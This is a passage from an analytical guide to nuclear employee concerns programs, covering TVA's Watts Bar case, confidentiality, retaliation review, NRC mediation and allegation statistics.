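A file can reveal who raised a concern even without a name, through a date, a job or a turn of phrase, so letting investigators read everything means more people can identify the worker. Withholding the files protects the worker but can leave investigators with a misleading summary of the problem, as NRC inspectors warned at Watts Bar in 1985.

Senior managers also have a legitimate interest in what the program learns. TVA's program had to tell them about trends that might discourage workers from speaking up. In a small department, a trend may involve only two people, so reporting it could identify them. A program could give its investigators the full file and give managers only totals large enough to hide individuals. It could also log everyone who opens a file, so that a reviewer could check whether people had followed the rule.

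### Outside investigators

Using outside investigators may avoid many of these problems, but managers can still reject what they find. In early 2016 a confidential informant told TVA's ECP that a chilled work environment existed at Watts Bar, and the program hired two people from outside TVA, one of them a former TVA manager, to investigate. They first interviewed 45 employees who worked shifts in the Operations Department. A third of them were not confident they could raise a safety or quality concern without fear of retaliation. The plant's senior managers rejected the finding when they heard it.

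A consulting firm, NTD, later reviewed the emails and the interviews with both investigators for the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *NTD Consulting Group, LLC's Assessment* (2017). NTD judged that the two had investigated independently. But ECP staff repeatedly edited their report, removing the term "chilled work environment" except where the investigators were quoting the informant. ECP staff also wrote the six-page executive summary, in which they called the problem a "degraded work environment." NTD could not find that phrase in the NRC's regulations or in industry publications on the subject. In NTD's view, the phrase's only value to TVA was that it carried no regulatory consequences. A later TVA analysis used it 28 times.

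Even after the ECP softened its investigators' language, its report was more candid than the preliminary conclusions of a separate management team. Lochbaum quotes an NRC investigation in which a Watts Bar vice president, writing in March 2016, called the two "miles apart." TVA then revised the team's report to bring it closer to the ECP's.

The company chose these investigators, received their draft and decided what the final version would say. One of them told the inspector general's office that he was not invited back for the second briefing, which he attributed to managers' reaction to the first. An outside investigator who hopes for more work has a reason to soften criticism. A contract can help by giving the investigator final control over the text, including the summary, and by requiring that the report go to someone above the managers it discusses. Managers who disagree can attach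 a reply.

### Lawyers and human resources

The company's lawyers have to protect it from liability, while the ECP has to find out what happened. These duties conflict when an accurate description of a problem is also a damaging admission. NTD found that instructions from TVA's general counsel prevented the ECP from concluding that there was a chilled work environment, though it could still conclude that there was none. Two years earlier, TVA had planned for the same lawyers to give ECP staff a clear understanding of the term. The public can't read the instructions because TVA claimed attorney-client privilege and the inspector general blacked out the relevant passages while looking into the claim.

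Lawyers may also investigate the workers who raise concerns. In March 2020 the NRC notified TVA of apparent violations in which a corporate manager had filed a complaint against an employee who had used the ECP. The general counsel's office investigated the employee, who spent nearly three months on paid leave and then left. The NRC described this as a constructive discharge, meaning that TVA had in effect forced the employee out. During one of these investigations, another employee told a TVA lawyer about a chilled work environment and then lost their job. TVA disputed the apparent violations.

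An ECP needs legal advice, especially about retaliation, but it can take advice on what the law requires while keeping control of the facts it reports. If the company's lawyers want to change a finding, they can put the change in a signed comment that stays in the file.

Human resources also has a conflict of interest, because it often advises on the discipline, transfers and layoffs that workers later describe as retaliation. Many companies send it complaints unrelated to safety so that disputes over promotion don't overwhelm the ECP. Duke Energy's *Nuclear Safety Concerns* page, for example, describes its ECP as independent and confidential and directs other concerns to human resources. But some cases involve both, as when a worker reports a bad weld and gets a poor appraisal a month later. If human resources treats the case as an appraisal dispute, it may end up reviewing a decision it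 approved. The ECP should make the initial decision about where such a case belongs.

### Workers whose employer is a contractor

Contractors' workers have to worry about two chains of command. The 1993 review team thought these workers might be particularly exposed to retaliation, because they had little job security and their supervisors were under pressure over cost and schedule. The team recognized that some might raise concerns to avoid a legitimate layoff. But others noticed things that permanent staff no longer did, because they had seen the same job done differently at another plant.

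The licensee's ECP is outside the contractor's management, which gives these workers some independence from their employer when they raise a concern. But because the licensee does not employ them, its ECP can get the weld inspected and still may have no power to stop the contractor from leaving the worker off the next job. A contractor's own ECP is closer to the employment decision, but it belongs to a company that wants to keep the licensee's business. Few of the programs in the 1993 census required contractors to have their own ECP.

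In 2006, TVA's larger contractors ran their own ECPs under the supervision of TVA's program, and their workers could also go straight to TVA, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General. This let workers take a concern about one company to the other.

Licensees have been wary of going further. When the NRC drafted its 2005 guidance, commenters objected to the suggestion that licensees review contractors' employment decisions that workers might see as retaliation. They said these reviews would interfere with contractors' management of their own staff and could make the licensee legally liable as a second employer. The NRC disagreed because it holds licensees responsible for work contractors do for them, but it reworded the passage to present the reviews as something to consider. It also accepted that some small contractors could not afford a formal program and said they could adopt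 the licensee's.

Licensees still have a reason to investigate discrimination by their contractors. When deciding on penalties for such discrimination, the NRC considers, under its policy statement, how reasonably the licensee oversaw the contractor and whether the licensee tried to investigate and resolve the matter.

### Who checks the program

The ECP can assess itself, or the company can bring in its quality auditors, staff from other utilities or someone who answers to the board. Self-assessment is cheap, but the ECP's own staff are the least likely to notice that workers avoid them. The company's auditors know the plant but may share a boss with the ECP, as they did at TVA, where quality assurance and the ECP were both part of Nuclear Oversight. NTD found that the auditors had last examined the ECP in 2013 and had no oversight of investigations that the general counsel carried out.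 An industry committee had published guides for evaluating ECPs, which a utility could give to an outside team.

TVA's inspector general also had a duty to review the program periodically, under a commitment TVA made to the NRC in 1986. Most licensees are ordinary companies without such an office. When the ECP interviewed 15 first-line supervisors at Watts Bar in 2016, 12 did not see the ECP as a place to take a concern. Eleven of them preferred the inspector general, whose office was separate from the nuclear organization and whom they trusted to keep them anonymous. However, TVA's managers questioned whether the inspector general had the authority to review events at Watts Bar.

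The NRC does not certify that a program is independent. In July 2019 Senator Edward Markey asked whether TVA's redesigned ECP gave employees an independent channel. In its *Responses to Questions*, the NRC answered that its orders to TVA did not dictate how to run the program. It had interviewed 12 people in Nuclear Oversight and found them willing to raise safety concerns through at least one channel. Someone who would speak only to the NRC would meet that standard, so the finding is almost no evidence about the ECP. The agency also reported that the redesign had no discernible effect on workers' willingness to use the program, which is more relevant but still measures use rather than independence.

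### The company still owns the program

In that redesign, TVA eliminated all five jobs in the ECP. It told employees that the new staff would "remain independent from management in its reporting structure," according to *Changes to TVA's whistleblower program draw fire from critics* in the *Times Free Press*. TVA's nuclear chief, Timothy Rausch, said that the old program had been reactive and that the new one needed people with different skills. He also said that TVA had not fired anyone and that the old staff could apply for other jobs.

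Billie Garde, a lawyer for four of the displaced staff, replied that TVA was removing the people who told management that its own conduct was the problem. The News Courier reported in *OSHA FILING* (2019) that three of them filed a retaliation complaint in November, alleging that TVA had forced them into lower-value jobs.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the old program had worked. TVA cited feedback that it was not an effective alternative, while Garde said that 90 percent of the employees who answered surveys had confidence in it. The supervisors' answers in 2016 give TVA's account some support. TVA may have had good reasons to replace the program, but some employees at its corporate offices told outside assessors that they were now more hesitant to raise concerns because they thought TVA had treated the ECP staff unfairly.

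No reporting line would have prevented this, because the company pays the staff and can abolish their jobs. The company can make that power harder to use, for example by requiring the board to approve the removal of the program's head, or by giving the head a fixed term and a right to explain a dismissal to the regulator. These protections would also make it harder to remove someone who is bad at the job. An outside overseer, like the one the NRC imposed at Millstone, goes further, but in ordinary times the company would be paying the overseer too.

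### Questions for an outsider

Someone checking whether an employee concerns program is independent should ask for names, dates and closed cases, because almost any company can produce a policy that says it is.

1. Who can dismiss the program's head or cut the budget, and does that person also answer for the plant's output?
2. Where did the staff work before, and where did the last few people to leave the program go?
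3. In the ten most recent cases, who ranked the concern and who investigated it? Did any of them work for the manager it was about?
4. When did the program last refuse to close a case because the department's answer was not good enough?
5. Who outside the program opened a file in the past year, and why?
6. Can managers or lawyers change an investigator's findings, and does the program keep the earlier drafts?
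7. Can a contractor's worker use the program without the contractor finding out, and what did the licensee do the last time such a worker alleged retaliation?
8. Who last audited the program, when, and do the auditor and the program's head have the same boss?

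## Handling a concern from first contact to closure

A good case file lets an outsider follow a concern from the day a worker raised it to the day someone checked the repair. The NRC describes most of the steps in its 2005 guidance but sets no deadlines for employee concerns programs (ECPs). It suggests that managers set their own target response times based on each concern's importance to safety. The NRC's commitments to send a 30-day acknowledgment letter and a six-month status letter apply to its own work on allegations, not to ECPs.

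### First contact

Workers usually reach an ECP by walking into its office, calling a hotline or leaving a note in a drop box. Duke Energy also accepts concerns by email and through an online form, which workers can open with a QR code.

Visiting the office gives the staff the best chance to understand the problem, but other people may see the worker go in. The NRC advises putting the office where workers can find it easily but still visit discreetly. It also suggests letting people report concerns during working hours. A technician who leaves a three-person crew for an hour will probably have to explain why, so the staff should offer to meet elsewhere. The NRC offers to call worried workers at home or meet them at a discreet location, and an ECP could do the same.

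A hotline is easier to use at night, but callers may wrongly assume that nobody can trace them. Outside business hours, for example, calls to the NRC's hotline go to an operations center that records them. An ECP that accepts anonymous calls should find out what its telephone system stores and tell callers.

A drop box protects the worker's identity well but gives the staff no chance to ask questions. If the note reads "check the pump," they may not know which pump. Someone also has to empty the box, and a long gap between the date on a note and the date in the case log suggests that this isn't happening often enough.

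In a small company, the first person to learn who raised a concern may be very senior. At Paragon, the supplier where a committee of executives runs the ECP, workers can use a form or write directly to a committee member, such as the chief executive or the head of human resources. Before writing, a worker needs to know whether that member will share the message with the rest of the committee.

The NRC recommends exit interviews and surveys because they can bring out concerns that people were not comfortable raising while they worked at the plant. It also suggests having a way to tell former workers the outcome if they want to know, so the program needs their private address or telephone number. An exit interview may come months after the worker noticed the defect. If serious concerns regularly come up first in exit interviews, something is wrong with the other channels.

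### Agreeing on what the concern is

The person who takes the report has to turn a conversation into something an investigator can check. The questions that the NRC asks callers are a useful starting point for an ECP:

- Which equipment, people or records does the concern involve?
- When did the problem occur?
- Why might it affect safety, and does it need immediate action?
- Did the worker see it, or hear about it from someone else?
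- Who else could provide information, and which records should an investigator read?

The NRC tells callers that they don't need to answer every question. ECP staff should do the same, because a technician may notice that a motor sounds wrong without knowing why.

The staff should then write the concern down, show it to the worker and change it until the worker accepts it. "Maintenance ignores the lubrication rules" would lead to a much larger investigation than "the crew put the wrong grease in pump B." The written version can go further than the worker intended, as happened at Watts Bar, or be too narrow if the staff record only the worker's example and miss the general problem.

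One conversation often contains several concerns. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024, an allegation typically includes one to three. A technician may report the grease, a missing record and a threat from the supervisor, and each needs its own answer. If the staff combine them, the plant may replace the grease and close the case without investigating the threat. Mistakes at this stage often go unnoticed until the worker reads the answer and says it is about something else.

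### What a promise of confidentiality can cover

The staff should explain the choice between a confidential and an anonymous report before the worker gives a name, because the report can no longer be anonymous after that.

Removing a name from a report often doesn't hide who raised the concern. Suppose three people serviced a pump on Thursday night and one of them, a technician, argued with the supervisor about the grease. A message that mentions Thursday night narrows the source to three people, and one that mentions the argument identifies the technician. If the technician has already complained to the supervisor, the ECP staff should explain that the supervisor may guess correctly however careful they are.

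An investigator can make the source harder to guess by widening the inquiry, for example by checking every motor the plant has greased since January instead of just one pump. They can also start from a record that anyone might have noticed, such as a storeroom receipt. They should interview all three members of the crew and ask them the same questions. Skipping the technician because the ECP already has their account would be as revealing as interviewing only the technician.

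This takes more time and can hide the detail that matters, as NRC inspectors warned at Watts Bar. The best check is to show the technician the version the investigator will get. The technician can see whether it still describes the problem, and will often know better than the staff which facts would reveal who raised the concern.

The worker may need protection from colleagues as well as managers. NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), an internal directive, lists stigmatization by coworkers among the reasons for protecting identities. A report that delays a restart or gets a popular supervisor into trouble can make someone unwelcome on a crew even if the company takes no action against them.

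#### When the name has to come out

Like the NRC, an ECP can't promise to keep a worker's name secret in all circumstances. If a worker says that someone falsified a record and no one else saw it happen, the company may be unable to act on the claim without the worker's testimony.

A program can still control how it discloses a name. The NRC's signed confidentiality agreements require it to ask for the worker's approval before disclosing a name because of an overriding safety issue or another agency's request. If the worker refuses or can't be reached, NRC staff must take the question to the commissioners. An ECP could likewise require someone outside the case to decide, and could tell the worker beforehand who will learn the name and why.

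Retaliation claims are the hardest to investigate without naming the worker. The NRC's March 2023 background paper *Allegations* says the agency normally does not investigate such a claim if the worker insists on confidentiality. An ECP can do slightly more, such as comparing all recent appraisals in a department, but it can't decide one person's case that way.

#### What anonymity costs

Anonymity protects a worker even if a member of the ECP staff is careless or disloyal, which a promise of confidentiality can't do. But it makes follow-up questions and feedback difficult, and the staff can't watch for retaliation against a worker they can't identify.

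The NRC considers a feedback process most effective if it is flexible enough to reach people who want to stay anonymous. A program could avoid some of this by giving each caller a case number and a date to call back, or by running a web page where the staff post questions and the worker answers under that number. It could also post its answer on a notice board, provided the answer doesn't identify anyone. None of these methods works unless the worker checks back, so the staff should ask their most important questions during the first contact.

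A breach of confidentiality may come to light when a supervisor asks a worker about a report or when colleagues start to mention it. In 1997 the NRC staff listed such breaches, along with slow or missing feedback, among the possible signs of an ineffective ECP. The list was part of a proposal that Callan later recommended withdrawing.

### The check that cannot wait

If the concern involves equipment, someone has to decide quickly whether that equipment can still do its job (its "operability") and whether the licensee must report the problem to the NRC.

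Keeping a concern confidential can leave a hazard in place. The people who run the plant can see reports in the corrective action program, but a report to the employee concerns program (ECP) may sit in a locked file while operators continue to rely on a faulty pump. The ECP therefore has to give the operators the technical facts at once, without the worker's name. If it can't describe the hazard without revealing who noticed it, it has to report the hazard anyway, and the staff should tell the worker before they do.

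The check can also be too shallow. If the technician says that a crew did the last pump test incorrectly, and an engineer replies that the pump passed that test, the engineer is relying on the evidence the technician is questioning. The file should record when the ECP heard of the problem, when the engineers decided and what they examined. A gap of several days between the first two, or a decision based only on paperwork, would be a reason to look more closely.

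### Ranking, investigation and repair

The NRC wants safety to be a primary factor in how the plant ranks a concern and how deeply it investigates. In practice, factors such as the cost of a repair or the reputation of the person complaining may also influence the ranking. A reviewer can test for this by comparing a few cases of similar importance. If concerns about an expensive system always wait longer, cost is probably affecting the order.

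For a significant problem, the NRC expects the evaluation to find the root cause, anything that contributed to it, and how far the problem extends. In the grease example, the root cause might be that the storeroom substituted one product for another without asking an engineer, and two similar labels might have contributed. The problem would extend to every motor that received the substitute. An investigator who checks only the reported pump will miss the other motors, and another crew may raise the same concern a few months later.

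Some concerns turn out to be wrong. An investigator may find that an engineer had approved the substitute but the crew had not heard. The worker deserves to see that evidence, and the company may still need to explain such approvals better. A concern may also be labeled "unsubstantiated" because the investigator found too little evidence either way, and the file should distinguish this from a finding that the concern was mistaken.

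Workers sometimes report their own mistakes. When someone identifies an error and promptly helps to correct it, the NRC suggests that managers treat this as a mitigating circumstance. The NRC doesn't suggest excusing every error, but punishing people who come forward can stop others from doing so, as it did at Watts Bar.

Repairs should also be made as quickly as their importance for safety requires. Comparing the closure date with the repair date will show whether someone closed the case with only a promise of repair.

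### Feedback and appeal

Workers judge a program partly by what they hear while they wait. The NRC recommends telling them when an evaluation is taking longer than expected, and sharing the proposed repair may also help. Privacy sometimes prevents a full answer. If the investigation led to discipline for a supervisor, ECP staff may be able to say only that the company acted on the finding.

A useful answer starts with the concern in the words the worker accepted. It then describes what the investigator examined, what they found and what the company will change. If the company decides not to change something, the answer should give the reason. The ECP should also deliver the answer privately, because a letter from the program on a desk in the maintenance shop reveals who used it.

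If the worker disagrees with the outcome, an appeal gives someone else a chance to find what the first investigator missed. The NRC mentions two possible models: alternative dispute resolution, such as mediation, and a differing professional opinion process, in which an expert can have a technical disagreement formally reviewed. The second is better suited to a technical dispute, such as whether a bearing will fail, than to a quarrel with a supervisor. Workers can also go to the NRC without appealing first.

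The NRC also considers it good practice to check from time to time whether people were satisfied with both the response and the process. A technician, for example, may still think the engineers are wrong about the grease but agree that they listened and explained themselves. If people got the repair they wanted but are unhappy with the process, the program has a problem that its repair records won't show. An appeal process that nobody uses is harder to interpret, because workers may be content or may think appealing is pointless.

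### Reviewing discipline before it takes effect

A company can prevent some retaliation by reviewing a dismissal, demotion or other penalty before imposing it. The NRC suggests that senior managers do this where needed, and sets out what makes an action retaliatory:

1. The worker has engaged in protected activity, such as reporting a safety concern.
2. Someone proposes an action that would harm the worker's pay, conditions or job.
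3. The company knows about the protected activity, even if the worker's direct supervisor does not.
4. The protected activity is at least part of the reason for the action.

Many people at a nuclear plant will meet the first condition because they report problems as part of their work. The last condition is usually the difficult one. The NRC suggests comparing the proposed penalty with normal practice and previous cases, and checking whether it fits the worker's earlier appraisals. A supervisor's request for an unusually fast decision is another warning sign.

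This review can conflict with confidentiality. If human resources asks the ECP whether a particular worker has used it, a "yes" reveals that the worker went to the program. One solution is to review all serious discipline in the same way and let the head of the ECP see the list of cases privately. The head can then ask for a closer look at a case without explaining why. This works better if the head sometimes does the same for people who have never used the program.

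A company may still discipline an employee who has reported a concern, as long as it does so for other reasons. If colleagues know that the employee had raised concerns, the NRC suggests that the company tell them, as far as privacy and the law allow, that managers reviewed the action and still want people to speak up, and explain why the action was not retaliation. This could reduce a chilling effect, but it would reveal the report to colleagues who didn't know about it.

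### The holding period

If a worker alleges retaliation anyway, the company can offer a holding period and keep paying the worker while someone examines the claim, as the 1993 review team had recommended. In its 1996 policy statement, the NRC said that this might calm feelings at the site and show other workers that managers wanted to hear concerns. The company does not have to admit that it retaliated. (In its 2005 guidance, the NRC also uses the term for postponing the disciplinary action itself.)

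The 1997 proposal set out how a holding period would run:

1. The company keeps paying the worker while it investigates, reconsiders the facts and negotiates with the worker.
2. After the company announces its final decision, the pay continues for two more weeks, so that the worker has time to complain to the Department of Labor.
3. If the worker does complain, the pay continues until the department makes a finding based on its initial investigation.

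The company could give the worker the old job back, assign a different one or grant paid leave, so it could keep someone off the site if their presence might affect safety. The worker could decline the arrangement. If the worker accepted paid leave, the NRC would not treat the company's failure to restore the old job as further discrimination, as long as the company gave the job back without harm to the worker's career if the department found in the worker's favor.

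The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) objected to letting the NRC order paid leave. In comments attached to Callan's paper, it argued that personal remedies belonged to the Department of Labor, and it cited a 1983 federal appeals court ruling that even the department could not order such leave. It also argued that an order would penalize a company before it had a hearing. NEI warned that workers could stay on the payroll for several months to a year merely by filing a complaint, and it expected baseless complaints, fewer early settlements and more litigation. It also doubted that paying one worker would make others feel any freer to speak up.

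The NRC staff dropped the idea of requiring holding periods. Callan cited possible legal problems, the potential for abuse and the comments the agency had received. The staff still supported voluntary holding periods. To get workers a remedy sooner, they had also drafted legislation that would make the department's reinstatement orders take effect as soon as an investigation found discrimination.

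NEI's legal arguments concerned an NRC order, so they give companies no reason to avoid voluntary holding periods. The risk of abuse also applies to a voluntary policy, but NEI gave no figures for it, and a company can limit the cost by investigating quickly. The NRC had suggested that companies might save money by avoiding lawsuits. The NRC's claim that a holding period reduces a chilling effect is plausible, but it offered no measurements either. The main weakness of a voluntary policy is that managers who would punish an employee for reporting a safety concern are unlikely to choose to keep paying that employee.

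### Mediation through the NRC

The NRC may offer mediation to a worker who brings it a retaliation claim, before any investigation. To qualify, the worker must describe facts that suggest retaliation under the same four conditions a company would examine. This is harder after an anonymous report, because the worker has to show that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew who had made the report. Having kept a copy of the report or the case number would help.

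The NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016) gives the worker ten days to respond to the offer of mediation and suggests allowing about 20 more days. If the worker accepts, an outside mediation firm asks the employer to take part, and the NRC normally waits no longer than a month for an answer. The two sides then have 90 days to settle, with a short extension if they have a good reason. If the worker is employed by a contractor, the contractor learns the worker's name, but the licensee learns only that someone has asked for mediation.

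NRC lawyers check that each settlement doesn't discourage the worker from reporting other concerns. If they accept it, the agency closes the claim without investigating. Any technical concern continues separately. The two sides can also use the licensee's own dispute resolution program. Neither option extends the worker's 180-day deadline for complaining to the Department of Labor, so a worker who waits for mediation to fail could lose the right to a personal remedy.

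Few claims reach a settlement. The NRC found that 41 percent of the discrimination concerns it received about reactors in 2024 met the four conditions. Across all the facilities it regulates, eight offers of mediation that year led to agreements to mediate, and one case settled. By the end of April 2025 the agency had not substantiated any of the year's discrimination concerns, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. In 83 percent of the closed cases that had met the conditions, the worker withdrew after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation. The figures don't show whether these workers had settled privately, changed their minds or become afraid.

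### When the NRC sends a concern back

If a worker avoids the ECP by going to the NRC, the ECP may still investigate the concern, because the licensee can assign the evaluation to the ECP when the NRC asks for one. If the allegation raises an urgent safety problem, the NRC asks the licensee to investigate immediately and take corrective action.

The policy of asking the licensee has long had critics. In 2009 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to an instruction that the NRC refer "as many allegations as possible" to the licensee, and wanted "many" changed to "few." The wording in the NRC's 2024 directive, "whenever possible and appropriate," leaves more room for judgment, but the agency still requests information from the licensee in every case involving an overriding safety issue.

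The description that reaches the ECP may identify the worker even if it leaves out their name, for the same reasons as in a confidential report. The investigator may also interview the worker without knowing that they made the allegation. The worker must then either repeat everything they told the NRC and risk being recognized, or leave something out and weaken the investigation.

The ECP can't ask the worker what the allegation meant or whether its answer is right. It reports to the NRC, which reviews the company's response and gives the worker its own conclusions. If the company has misunderstood the concern, the NRC has to notice the mistake, because it is the only party in touch with both sides. A worker who stays in contact with the NRC can help by checking the agency's summary of the concern at the start and challenging its conclusions at the end.

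Because the NRC considers workers' objections before it contacts the company, a worker who has avoided the ECP should explain why. A specific reason, such as "only three people know about this" or "the ECP's manager is a friend of my supervisor," gives the NRC more to act on than "I don't trust them." The worker can't veto the NRC's request to the company, however, and an objection won't stop it if there is an overriding safety issue.

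An ECP that receives such a request should not try to find out who went to the NRC. If the ECP has already investigated the same concern, the company should give the request to someone else, because the worker is in effect appealing the first answer.

### An invented case

The plant, people and dates in this example are invented, as are the program's time limits of one day for the first equipment check and two weeks between updates.

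On Thursday, February 27, a three-person night crew services the motor of pump B, a standby cooling pump. The storeroom has run out of the usual grease, and the supervisor tells the crew to use another kind. One technician objects, but the supervisor insists that the two are equivalent. The following Monday the technician visits the employee concerns program (ECP).

| Date | What happens | Who knows who reported it |
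|---|---|---|
| March 3 | The technician reports confidentially and accepts this wording: "The motor of pump B contains a grease that nobody has approved for it." The ECP representative passes this to the shift manager. By evening, engineers have measured the bearing's temperature and vibration and judged that the pump can still do its job. Licensing staff decide that the plant need not report the matter to the NRC. | The ECP representative |
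| March 4 | The ECP ranks the concern as high, because the wrong grease could damage the bearing later. The representative writes to an investigator at another plant and copies in the maintenance department. | The ECP representative |
| March 5 | The supervisor reads the message and asks the technician, in front of the crew, why they went to the ECP. | The supervisor and the crew have guessed |
| March 6 | The ECP begins to repair its mistake. | The maintenance manager also knows, with the technician's consent |
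| March 17 | The investigator confirms that nobody approved the grease. A different crew replaces it, and the ECP updates the technician. | No one new |
| March 27 | The ECP gives its answer. The technician appeals, because the answer covers only pump B. | No one new |
| April 10 | An engineer from another plant, who played no part in the first answer, finds the same grease in two more motors. The ECP updates the technician. | No one new |
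| April 24 | Crews finish replacing the grease, and the storeroom starts asking engineers to approve substitutes. The ECP updates the technician. | No one new |
| April 28 | The ECP inspects the work, explains the result to the technician and closes the case. | No one new |

The representative made a mistake in the March 4 message. It left out the technician's name but said that someone had "argued with the supervisor about the grease," which could identify the technician because no one else had done so.

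The technician calls the ECP on the afternoon of March 5. The representative admits the mistake and lists everyone who received the message. The next day the ECP withdraws the message and sends a new one asking about all the motors the plant has greased since January. This limits the damage, but the supervisor still knows what the first message revealed. The maintenance manager therefore reminds the supervisor that retaliation is illegal, and agrees that no discipline against any of the three crew members will take effect until someone outside the department has reviewed it. The ECP also changes its procedure so that workers see the description of their concern before the ECP sends it out.

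On April 7 the supervisor proposes giving the technician a written warning for arriving late and asks for approval the same day. The reviewer finds that the other two crew members have been late just as often without receiving a warning, and rejects the request. The unequal treatment is reason enough to stop the warning, so the reviewer does not have to prove why the supervisor proposed it. The ECP opens a separate case about the supervisor's conduct, and the technician agrees to be named in it. That case is still open when the grease case closes.

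## Counting how much a program is used

The invented grease case would count as two concerns in its program's total for the year, one about the grease and one about the supervisor's conduct. It would count as one if the staff had kept both in one file. Licensees do not routinely publish how many concerns their programs receive, and no industry-wide figure has been found. The NRC published no case counts from its 1993 census of employee concerns programs (ECPs).

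### The few published counts

Most of the public figures come from TVA's inspector general. For its 2006 report, *Concerns Resolution Program*, the office reviewed 248 files that programs at TVA's nuclear sites had closed between June 2004 and May 2006. TVA's own program had closed 126 of them, and two contractors' programs had closed the other 122. In May 2006, 7,294 people had access to the plants, so the programs closed about 1.8 files a year for every 100 workers.

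| Program | Period | Count | Workforce | Per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETEAM at Fermi 2, during construction | First year | 1,300 concerns | Not given | 20 workers used it |
| TVA, whole nuclear division | Before February 1986 | Over 5,800 concerns | Not given | Unknown |
| TVA and two contractors | June 2004 to May 2006 | 248 closed files | 7,294 | 1.8 files a year |
| TVA, without nuclear construction | Fiscal 2013 and 2014 | 371 closed cases | Not given | Unknown |

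The 20 workers per 100 at Fermi and the 1.8 files per 100 at TVA can't be compared directly, because the first figure counts people at a construction site and the second counts closed files at operating plants. The number of closed files can also differ from the number of concerns received, because one file can hold several concerns, and a program that clears an old backlog will close many files even in a year when few concerns come in.

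The last row of the table has its own complications. According to TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Nuclear Employee Concerns* (2016), TVA's ECP sorted whatever came in into four categories:

- A "concern" was a matter that needed an investigation, such as a safety problem or a claim of retaliation. It also included anything the NRC or TVA's lawyers had sent to the program.
- A "rapid resolution" was something the staff expected to settle within a few days.
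- A "referral" went to another office, such as human resources.
- A "contact" was a conversation after which the worker wanted no action.

The 371 cases include the first three categories but not contacts, so a technician who asked for advice and left would not appear. TVA's computer system could not separate out files opened only to track a contractor's case, so the total also includes an unknown number of those. Another company that counted differently could receive the same visits and phone calls and report half or twice as many cases.

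TVA's employee concerns program gave plant managers informal monthly reports, but the number of new files was wrong in four of the nine written reports for Browns Ferry and nine of the 23 for Sequoyah.

A company can also ask workers whether they have ever used the program. In 2006, 10.5 percent of the 181 TVA employees interviewed said they had, and in five earlier surveys since 1996 the share ranged from 9 to 17 percent. This method counts people instead of files, so it avoids the problem of categories. But the question covers a worker's whole time at the company, so the share would fall only slowly if people stopped using the program.

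### Allegations to the NRC

The NRC publishes much more about the concerns that reach it directly. It received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024, including 261 in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2023*, allegations about reactors rose from 125 in 2020 to 182 in 2023, and those about other users of nuclear material, the other main source, rose from 46 to 88. Earlier totals were higher. The NRC gave a range of 200 to 500 a year for 2016 to 2020.

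These totals are a poor measure of workers' reporting because they include allegations from private citizens, such as people who notice radioactive products for sale online. They also include suspected wrongdoing identified by a licensee's managers or the NRC's own staff. In 2024, licensees acting officially raised 48 percent of the wrongdoing concerns.

The figures for "onsite sources" are more useful. They cover current and former employees of the licensee and its contractors, together with anonymous callers, whom the NRC assumes to be workers. Counting only these sources can reverse a trend. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, reports that allegations about Millstone rose from 11 in 2011 to 19 in 2012, while those from workers fell from 11 to nine.

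As of July 2025, the latest report on the NRC's *Allegations Annual Reports* page was for 2024, but the site tables include later figures. The next table gives the figures for nine sites, including those with the highest peaks, from the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received*. The last column covers only half a year.

| Site | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
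|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle, new reactors | 28 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| South Texas | 15 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Columbia | 11 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Watts Bar | 6 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| River Bend | 1 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| St. Lucie | 5 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Quad Cities | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Point Beach | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Millstone | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The figures are provisional. In January 2026 the NRC listed five allegations for the Wolf Creek plant in 2025, and by June it listed six. The NRC also leaves a site out of a table if the agency received no allegations of the kind the table counts. Seabrook, in New Hampshire, is missing from the onsite table for this reason, although it appears in the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which covers all outside sources. A reader looking for plants where workers never contact the NRC therefore has to check which sites are missing.

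The regulator received a median of three onsite allegations per operating site in 2024. At a site with 900 workers, that is about 0.3 per 100 workers. TVA's programs closed files at more than five times that rate in the mid-2000s. The comparison is rough because it uses one company's figures and industry-wide figures from two decades later, but it suggests that a program's own count may be several times larger than the regulator's.

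Larger sites usually produce more allegations, so the NRC adjusts for size when it decides which sites to review. It reviews a site with one reactor or fewer than 800 people if the site's allegation count is more than 2.25 times the median. The multiple is 3 for sites with two reactors or 800 to 1,000 people, and 4.5 for larger sites. With a median of three, the smallest counts that trigger a review are 7, 10 and 14. Only St. Lucie in Florida and Quad Cities in Illinois met the criteria for review in 2024.

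Some of the variation below those thresholds is probably chance. If allegations arrived independently at an average of three a year, a site would still receive seven or more about one year in 30, and 11 or more, as Quad Cities did, about one year in 3,000. In practice, allegations are not independent, because an angry worker may file several or a whole crew may file over the same bad decision. A jump from two to five at a single plant therefore means very little.

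### Why a low count has no single meaning

If few workers use a program, their supervisors may be dealing with problems well. In TVA's 2006 survey, nine out of ten employees said they would take a safety problem to their supervisor first. If supervisors fix these problems, few will reach the program, and a rise in the number that do could mean that supervisors have stopped fixing them.

Workers may also not know that the program exists. The NRC interviewed 550 contractor employees at TVA in 1993 and found that 24 percent had not heard of their employer's ECP. A year later, the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Summary of TVA's Concerns Resolution Program* (1994) reported that only 4 percent of 856 people asked the same question had not heard of it. When a company advertises its program that successfully, the count may go up without anything at the plant getting worse.

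A low count may also mean that workers are afraid to use the program. The NRC received 143 complaints about San Onofre, a plant in California, over five years, compared with an average of 25 for other plants, according to Inside Climate News' *Workers at San Onofre Nuclear Plant Report Culture of Fear, Deep Mistrust*. In 2010 the NRC warned the plant's managers that some employees were too afraid of retaliation to tell them about safety concerns or use the company's hotline.

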